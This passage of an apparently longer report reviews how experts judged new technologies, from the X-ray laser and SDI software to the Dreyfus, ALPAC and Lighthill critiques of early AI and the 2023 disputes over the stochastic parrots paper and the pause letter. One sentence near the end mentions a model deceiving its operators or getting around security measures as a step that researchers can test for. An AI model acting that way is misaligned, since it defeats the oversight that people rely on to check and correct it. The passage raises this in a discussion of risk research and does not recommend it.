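The Americans were slower. On 11 July 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee sent Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, a report that disappointed him. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that he received a draft of the British report within days. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, had also received British reports, but the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant recalled finding that Briggs had put them in his safe (reproduced in Ptak 2008). On 6 November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) told the government that explosive fission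 might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years.

The academy's July and November reports were less than four months apart. The delay was 20 months if counted from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, but the British spent much of that time on necessary checks. American officials gave the question a low priority, though they never took the view that a bomb was impossible. They raised the priority after people who had started as skeptics persuaded them with a specific calculation.

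### Teller's laser

A nuclear bomb also powered the X-ray laser, which physicists at California's Lawrence Livermore laboratory hoped to turn into a weapon. A small bomb would explode in space, surrounded by thin rods. Its radiation would excite the atoms in the rods, making them emit X-rays in step with one another, mostly along each rod's length. Each rod would send a narrow beam at a Soviet missile in the instant before the explosion destroyed the rod.

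In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) followed. Edward Teller, a co-founder of Livermore known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, promoted the X-ray laser to Reagan's officials. In December 1983 he wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about Super-Excalibur, a more powerful version that nobody had yet tested in a nuclear explosion. He said a single module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

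Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at Livermore, thought these letters too optimistic and technically wrong. He drafted corrections to both men. In his draft to Nitze, he wrote that a weapon like the one Teller described was "Not impossible, but very unlikely", and that at current funding even the basic version, Excalibur, would not reach its intended brightness that century. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send either letter, and Woodruff sent neither. He resigned his post in October 1985.

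Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) that the laboratory's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made claims similar to most of those he objected to. This complicates the usual account, in which Woodruff is the honest insider and Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood are the salesmen. About two weeks after drafting his correction to Keyworth, Woodruff sent Keyworth and others a memorandum describing two of the three results as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". He also wrote in an internal draft that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept", but left that out of the version he sent to the Department of Energy.

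GAO compared Teller's claims with the laboratory's official statements. This could show that the claims resembled the statements but not that either were true, and GAO did not decide who was right. The scientists it interviewed disagreed, and nobody could say how close a result had to be to count as "quantitative" agreement. Wood had briefed the director of the CIA using test results that the laboratory later found to be incorrect. When asked in Congress in 1986 whether any quantitative data supported Teller's desk-sized weapon, Batzel said there were none.

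Woodruff was closer to the work than the laser's promoters and had more doubts, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict. But he also had a programme to fund. The laboratory's dates for Excalibur assumed budgets that never arrived, so it could always blame Congress for a missed date. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that promising accounts of the laser's progress had helped Livermore win more federal money.

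### What the laser did for the Strategic Defense Initiative

Teller's letters cannot have caused Reagan's decision, because he wrote them after the speech. Earlier briefings might have contributed. Livermore's scientists gave a White House panel an estimated date for Excalibur in June 1982, and by February 1983, a month before the speech, that date had slipped by a few years. But Reagan's programme covered many other weapons. A reader whose letter appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *The Whistle Blower* recalled that Teller had sat on an Air Force panel whose missile defence plan did not include the X-ray laser.

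GAO also noted that if the Soviet Union could build the laser, American satellites might not survive, so the United States would have to design its defences to withstand it. Officials could therefore justify the research whether they saw the laser as a promising weapon or a threat. An investigator for the Department of Energy found that the officials who had heard Teller and Wood did not feel misled, since they were used to scientists advocating visionary technologies. That may be true, but they also had reasons not to admit being fooled. After the GAO report came out, the energy secretary told weapons scientists to keep their disagreements private (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

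### Parnas and the physicists

In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for years on military aircraft, resigned from a panel advising on the computers that would run the defence. He objected to the software rather than the weapons. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with the difference between software and a bridge. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. A small change in a program's input can change its output completely, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all.

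Engineers usually deal with software faults by testing programs in realistic use and repairing them. Parnas argued that they could not do this for a missile defense system. They would have to write the program without knowing how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, nobody could stage a full nuclear attack to test it, and the war would be over too quickly for programmers to fix anything. He concluded that even if the system worked, "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

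McCarthy (1985), a founder of AI research, wrote that critics of this kind were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. He was using competence to separate critics who deserved a hearing from those who did not, but the charge fits Parnas badly, because Parnas had consulted extensively on defence projects and said he did not object to weapons research. Members of the panel he had left gave a better answer. In a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described by Bowyer (2002), they argued that engineers could build the defence from loosely connected parts and test them separately. This would make errors less likely to spread, but engineers would still not know what the enemy's decoys would look like.

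In 1987 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, published a study of laser and particle-beam weapons. *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, estimated that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. One type of ground-based laser needed ten thousand times more energy in each pulse. The report left open whether the weapons could work, and said that "a decade or more" of intensive research would be needed before anyone could make an informed decision.

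They reported that scientists had demonstrated an X-ray laser but had not shown that it could be militarily useful. They had originally planned not to evaluate lasers powered by nuclear explosions, because the subject was classified, but a subcommittee did review the progress. Outsiders could not check Livermore's underground tests in their own laboratories, as they could with Fermi's neutron experiments.

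The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* argued that the physicists had not justified their estimate of a decade of research. The objection has some force, since even people who know the physics can only guess how long research will take. But the estimate probably changed little beyond giving opponents of the programme a respectable reason for cuts they already wanted. Physics Today reported that the SDI office had already turned to interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them, and both houses of Congress were already set on cutting SDI's 1988 request by $2 billion or more.

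The skeptics' judgement of the X-ray laser has held up for four decades. By 1993, work on the laser had ended, and the United States had stopped the nuclear tests that Livermore needed to develop it. That year, the Clinton administration renamed the missile defence programme and dropped the plan for a shield in space. The government had spent about $30 billion on the programme by then.

### What such stories can prove

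Someone who fears an AI model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can cite Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of atomic energy, while someone who doubts the danger can cite Teller's overselling of the X-ray laser. Both examples are true, but neither can be used to estimate how likely today's experts are to be wrong.

People are more likely to remember experts' mistakes than their correct judgments. Suppose experts dismiss 100 technologies and are right about 95 of them. If writers retell four of the five errors but only two of the 95 correct dismissals, two-thirds of the retold cases will be errors, although the experts were wrong only 5% of the time. Failed promises are overrepresented in the same way, because a laser that never worked makes a better story than a radar that arrived a year late.

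The cases help show when doubts about reliability matter. A bomb has to work once, at a time its makers choose, so these doubts were a poor reason to ignore it. A missile shield has to work the first time, against an enemy trying to defeat it, so the same doubts were close to decisive. Similarly, doubts about reliability are a poor reason to ignore an AI system that writes attack code, but they matter much more when deciding whether to trust one that calculates drug doses.

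To find out how often governments act on false alarms, researchers need a list of cases that weren't chosen for their fame. Hansen and Tickner tried to compile one for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating harmless things. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67%, that the suspected risk didn't exist.

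| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Governments took no action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. The swine flu case was the most harmful. In 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at an American army base, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials linked it to a rare nerve disease and suspended the programme. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee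 never properly discussed this. Some members feared that distribution would then take too long.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their evidence is too weak to support this. They did not count missed warnings by the same method, and their 88 cases are accusations of false alarm, mostly from a handful of authors, rather than a sample of all regulations. They do show that critics of regulation often cite bad examples, which is a fair point against the critics because they had every reason to choose their strongest cases.

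The result also depends on how one treats the undecided cases. Hansen and Tickner considered 32 cases settled, 28 as real risks and four as false alarms, so one in eight was a false alarm. If half of the 32 undecided cases proved harmless, and governments had regulated all of them, the share would rise to 20 out of 64, or nearly a third. Some of the real risks are also disputed. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that an earlier version of the analysis counted some risks as real because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions about them, or because a study had found an association that might not be causal. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their definition also leaves out harm from alarms that governments rejected, such as the fall in vaccination among British children during the MMR scare, when no government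 withdrew the vaccine.

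## Early AI: Dreyfus, the ALPAC report and the Lighthill report

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Over the next sixteen years the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the ALPAC committee and the mathematician James Lighthill each compared promises of this kind with the results and found that the results fell short. They were judging whether the research deserved funding, and nobody had asked them whether the machines might be dangerous.

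### Dreyfus at RAND

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a brother, Stuart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired Hubert through this connection to evaluate the AI work led by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

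Dreyfus's best criticism came from checking claims against the record. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that the theorem, on the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, is one of the first in Euclid, and that Pappus had published the same proof around AD 300. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had described their chess program as good in the opening. Dreyfus noted that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in its last official game, in October 1960.

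Dreyfus also had a theory of why progress had stalled. Simon and Newell had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, who began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through the possible moves. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. But he thought the player had "zeroed in" on the rook, guided by a vague awareness of the whole board, rather than checking the pieces one after another. He asked why people would ever switch to slow conscious counting if they had found the rook by fast unconscious counting.

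A quick, rough judgement can pick out a few moves that are worth checking slowly. DeepMind's AlphaZero program combined the two in 2017, using a neural network to suggest promising moves and a search to examine them.

Dreyfus's argument about everyday problems was stronger. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past results, but the race may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. A program that tries to consider them all never finishes, and one with a fixed list will sometimes miss a fact that decides the race. He concluded that digital computers could not handle ordinary language or loosely defined problems, and his table of intelligent activities listed "None" as the kind of program suited to them.

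In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and lost. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, attacked him at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, finding "nothing but muddle" in his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of his day. That is a fair defence of his statement that no program could yet play even amateur chess. But he had also written that if programmers kept refining a chess program's definitions of ideas such as "danger", they would eventually reach fundamental limits, because each definition would depend on the others. Beating one weak player could not refute this. IBM's Deep Blue came much closer to refuting it when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon's chess forecast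 had come true 30 years late, and his forecast about theorems took longer still.

Dreyfus was right that programmers would not capture everyday understanding by writing down rules. He had observed that people learn such skills from examples, and language models also learn from examples. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer whose single components have no simple, easily described function, but wrongly assumed that it would have to be an entirely new device. Neural networks fit Shannon's description fairly well, and they run on digital chips.

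### How ALPAC judged machine translation

Dreyfus considered translation the field's clearest failure. He quoted Anthony Oettinger, who had built an early mechanical dictionary and later called the outlook "grim". Oettinger was also a member of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded translation research for about a decade and wanted advice on what to do next.

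ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two grounds for funding machine translation research, as basic science or as a way of meeting a practical need. The committee chose the practical test because the funding agencies' aims had mostly been practical. It therefore compared the machines with the human translators the government could hire instead, and didn't need to decide whether a machine could understand Russian.

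Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, sets out what the committee found:

- **Cost.** Agencies paid human translators between $9 and $66 per thousand words. Unedited machine output took about twice as long to read. An agency pays a translator once but loses time with every reader, so the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers.
- **Speed.** The Air Force's system, whose output people corrected by hand, took 109 days to deliver a document. Outside contractors took at least 65, and the fastest human service could translate 50 pages in 15.
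- **Quality.** Readers could decipher most of the raw output, but it was "sometimes misleading and sometimes wrong".

There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

Hutchins shows that the comparison was faulty. The committee printed clumsy samples from four systems beside cleaner sentences from a 1954 demonstration. But two of the four systems were unfinished prototypes, and the demonstration could handle only a small, carefully chosen set of sentences. The committee also defined machine translation as translation without human editing, so every system that needed an editor counted as a failure. When translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw little difference. The report quoted one of the dissatisfied translators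 at length.

Most of ALPAC's nine recommendations concerned better ways to evaluate translations, faster human translation and machine aids such as glossaries. Some scientists feared that the report would also end research on computers and language in general, so Pierce added a statement asking for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for that research.

According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years. But the decline had already begun. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, though work at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Nelson (1967), writing in Science a few months after the report, found few American projects left and wrote that the "bloom is now off the rose".

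The committee was right about the systems it examined. Its statement that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation was cautious, but the public and many scientists took it to mean that the task was hopeless. One of the prototypes it criticised was probably a forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. Both had people who needed the gist of a document, a use ALPAC had given little weight.

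### Lighthill's three categories

In 1971 Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids and had no experience in AI. Agar (*What is science for?*, 2020) found his expenses claim in the archives, for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day. The council published his survey with replies by four other scientists, a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

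Lighthill divided AI into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, "Building Robots", was meant to be a bridge between the two, and also included chess programs and programs that used language. He thought A and C had disappointed people but had respectable achievements. He thought B had failed, and that AI was therefore not a coherent field.

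Lighthill did much of this boundary-work by sorting research into categories A, B and C. He defined a robot as a device that mimics human functions without usefully replacing people, so anything useful belonged in another category. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that B should stand for "Basic" research into how any intelligent system could work, and that A and C depended on its ideas. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. Agar notes the irony that Michie had drawn a very similar map for the same council in the 1960s, with a bridge between the two ends marked by a question mark.

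Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, which is how the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. Suppose a chess player always has 30 legal moves. Looking two moves ahead, one for each side, means examining 900 sequences. Four moves ahead means 810,000, and eight means about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further in the same time. Programs reduce the search by using heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising lines, but Lighthill pointed out that people had supplied these rules. In chess, he wrote, "the intelligence contribution is human".

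McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that finding good heuristics was a large part of their subject. Sutherland thought nobody could yet say how far heuristics would go. Both were right that the argument ruled out only blind search. AlphaZero later learned its own heuristics by playing against itself.

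But Lighthill declined to speculate beyond the twentieth century. He reported a general view that nobody would build highly general systems that learned from a large body of knowledge before the century ended, and that forecast has held up. Scientists who wrote to him in 1972 had predicted an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and one exceeding human intelligence by 2000, and those forecasts failed. Lighthill was less accurate about particular tasks. He described the recognition of handwriting as apparently "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

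In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution on whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh. In his written review of Lighthill's report, McCarthy conceded that AI research had been "only moderately successful" and said he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs had not risen above the level of an experienced amateur by 1978. The bet was with David Levy, an international master, who won it by beating the best program of the day.

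### How far the report caused the cuts

In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) calls the report's impact "seismic" and writes that British funding for basic AI research quickly dried up. The timing is consistent with the report causing the cuts, but the council already had doubts. According to Agar, the council steered Lighthill before he began his supposedly independent review. Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers, and the council seems to have worried about the cost.

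Edinburgh also had internal problems. Gregory had left in 1970, and the remaining staff quarrelled over administration and access to machines. According to Bushell, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had moved to Edinburgh to study the mind, sided with Lighthill against his colleague Michie. Even Sutherland told the council that much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories and that spending £1 million at once would be unwise.

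Lighthill made no costed recommendations. His report probably gave the council a respectable scientific reason for cuts it was already inclined to make, and probably deepened them by discouraging everyone else. British AI did not get another major programme until the early 1980s.

### The perceptron proof

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described two rival schools in early AI. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other used statistics and took learning as its model. The second school's best-known machine was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to eventually walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

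A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Papert, who belonged to the rival school, proved that such machines cannot do certain things, the simplest being to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*, because either input alone must switch the machine on. Their sum is therefore greater than 2*t*. The machine must also stay off when neither input is on, so *t* cannot be negative. The sum of the weights is then also greater than *t*, and the machine wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

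The proof is correct, but it applies only to a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. Adding a middle layer solves the problem. One unit in that layer detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. In 1969 researchers had no good general method for training the middle layers. Minsky and Papert suspected that larger networks would be sterile too, but they presented this as a judgement and did not prove it.

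The sociologist Mikel Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) examines how this limited result came to be treated as a general refutation. He argued that specialists could still interpret the proofs in several ways, but that an interpretation ruling out neural networks prevailed as the logic-based school gained funding and authority. An official who asked in 1975 whether neural networks had a future would probably have heard that mathematicians had shown they did not. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, researchers kept the story but changed its ending. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

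### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Enthusiasts soon influenced far larger amounts of funding. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might take over the computer industry. Britain restored large-scale support for AI through its Alvey programme. The US Defense Department's research agency started the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles.

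Governments changed course mainly because they feared a foreign rival, and Lighthill's critics had still not won the scientific argument. In 1972, Lighthill had cited the Japanese government's plan to spend £40 million on factory automation as an example of the specialised work he favoured.

The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. It had produced working parallel computers and trained many researchers, but its machines did not converse or reason as its planners had hoped. Strategic Computing spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Some of that money paid for useful advances in computer hardware, but the programme did not achieve the general machine intelligence its promoters had described. ALPAC had put American spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million, though Hutchins thinks the true figure for translation research was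 nearer $12 million or $13 million. Adjusted for inflation, Strategic Computing still cost roughly twenty times as much.

### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Researchers call this the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Dreyfus gave an early example in a footnote about programs that chose share portfolios the way investment managers did. He thought the intelligence lay in working out the rules, and that the programs showed only that the task was simple enough to write down. By that standard no conventional program could count as intelligent, because someone has to write down its rules first.

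Enthusiasts helped create the problem. Paul Armer of RAND had proposed measuring progress by tasks that only humans could yet do, and which were "therefore incontestably 'thinking'". By that standard, a task stops counting as thinking once a machine can do it.

Changing the test can still be good science. McCarthy expected master-level chess to require more than better search, such as recognising the patterns that players call chess ideas. Deep Blue surpassed that level mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second. This gave anyone who had shared McCarthy's view a good reason to think less of chess as a test of general intelligence. McCarthy had also complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Critics who revise a test should be able to say what the old one failed to measure and what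 would change their minds, before the next result arrives.

The distinction mattered to the Science Research Council because it was paying partly to learn how intelligence works. It would matter much less to an official trying to protect hospital networks from attack. A mistaken funding decision is also easier to reverse, as Britain showed with Alvey, although it had lost most of a decade by then. The Lighthill report hardly discusses harm. Longuet-Higgins came closest in the last sentence of his contribution, where he feared that automation pursued without regard to the study of the mind would probably "inflict multiple injuries on human society".

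## Stochastic parrots and the 2023 pause letter

By 2021 some skeptics, unlike Lighthill, were arguing that AI did harm, and that language models did so despite understanding nothing. Two years later they were quarrelling in public with researchers who feared that the models were becoming too capable, though both groups wanted governments to act.

### The argument of 2021

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns in training. Two years after BERT, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion.

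Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had already set out the theory behind the paper with Alexander Koller in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to imitate one of them by noticing which words follow which. Then the other is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't give a useful answer. Bender and colleagues argued that language models are in the same position and succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". They called such a model a stochastic parrot because it joins words according to probability, without reference to meaning, and readers supply the meaning.

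Most of the harms they described don't depend on this theory and would be the same if models understood every word. Training one model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. Text from the web overrepresents young people and rich countries, and models trained on it repeat its prejudices. The collections were also too large for anyone to document properly. The theory matters more for two other harms. People may trust or be hurt by fluent text because they imagine a mind behind it, and researchers may chase test scores with ever larger models instead of studying how language understanding works. They wanted researchers to weigh the costs before building a model, to choose and document its training text, and to look for methods that didn't rely on size.

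Gebru and another author, Margaret Mitchell, led Google's team on AI ethics. Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. In *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter they say ‘ignores the actual harms’*, Coldewey (2023) describes the authors as known partly for being pushed out over the paper. The episode made the paper famous, but it isn't evidence about whether language models understand anything.

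The theory has held up less well than the list of harms. Language models have since written working software and mathematical proofs, so either manipulating form can achieve much more than the octopus story suggests, or the models do more than manipulate form. Some evidence supports the second possibility. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Training has also changed since the 2021 paper, which defined a language model as a system trained to predict text. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and they reward reasoning models for correct answers. Bender can still reply that no model has a speaker's intentions, but that claim concerns how models produce text rather than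 what they can do.

Bender has kept to her view, and in 2025 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. Other critics have stopped arguing about what the models can do. In *A natural language interface for everyday life*, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta market their models. They think debunking the companies' claims is not enough, because the marketing also presents human abilities as interchangeable skills for sale, which helps justify insecure work whether or not the claims are true. New models can't disprove this argument, but it doesn't help governments decide which dangers are real.

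### Two letters and a sentence

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* was dated 22 March 2023 and released the following week. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. To show that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", they cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a study by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

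The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, denied that the letter aimed to slow a competitor and said Musk had no part in drafting it.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, replied to the pause letter on 31 March. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected,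 such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

The letter's critics exaggerated when they complained that it dealt with none of the harms already under way. Its signatories had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and had objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", though they had not mentioned exploited workers or stolen data. The two groups' demands were more alike than their language suggested. They disagreed mainly over the pause itself and over whether regulators should watch computing power and future abilities or data and labour practices.

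On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in California, published a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The sentence didn't explain how AI might kill everyone or ask for any particular law, so it was easy to sign for the heads of companies that had not paused their AI work. Around the same time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future*, Altman suggested that planned European rules might force OpenAI to leave Europe.

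Politicians soon took up the subject. *Big bang, low bar* notes that it came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The statement probably helped, although ChatGPT's success had already caught ministers' attention. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute raised its demands, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. So far, 134,015 people have signed.

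### Who called whom unscientific

The pause letter opened with the claim that "extensive research" had shown the profound risks of AI systems with human-competitive intelligence. The first work it cited for this was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors denied that any such system existed. Tegmark responded in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that a citation only meant the cited authors endorsed that one sentence, but this was the sentence they rejected. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the letter also cited, had a similar complaint. She had argued that existing AI could already worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war without approaching human intelligence.

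Mitchell told Reuters that the signatories had treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", and Bender called some of their claims "unhinged". In their reply, Gebru and colleagues described longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is among the most important things people can do now, as a dangerous ideology. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's research institute DAIR, dismissed the May statement as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", a criticism close to Vinsel's charge of criti-hype.

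Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, also called the warnings unscientific, but he opposes regulation. In a podcast interview described in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he argued that the warnings are religious speculation because they contain no testable hypothesis. His own beliefs are no more testable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes his manifesto as holding that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". An unsolved problem can't disprove this claim, because someone who believes it can always answer that more technology is needed.

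The critics are right that no experiment can measure the probability of human extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that it is still sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating effects. Researchers can also test for the steps that would lead to such an event, such as a model deceiving its operators or getting around security measures. The May statement was too short to name any of these steps, so readers had little basis for judging it except its signers' reputations.

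### Four positions

Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. LeCun thought his fellow winners were badly wrong about the danger of AI. He and Bender both thought language models were overrated, but they wanted different laws.

| Position | Some who have held it | What they have asked of governments |
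|---|---|---|
| AI is able and dangerous | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Slow the largest projects, audit them, create strong regulators |
| AI is overrated but does harm now | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru | Force companies to disclose their data and answer for their products |
| AI is overrated, so strict rules are premature | Yann LeCun | Leave research and development alone |
| AI is able but will spread slowly | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Make society more resilient, without restricting who may build models |

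In *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, Bengio says that a six-month pause "is not going to be enough" but that people have to start somewhere. He wanted countries to negotiate over AI as they had over nuclear weapons.

LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debating existential risk was very premature until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat. He also called regulating research and development counterproductive. In an interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he compared AI with the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving it over decades. He expected machines to become smarter gradually, leaving time to add safeguards at every stage. Meta was giving away its models for others to build on, and strict licensing would have made this harder. *There's Little Evidence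 for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies, also opposed a powerful new oversight body. It rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons because AI isn't mainly a military technology.

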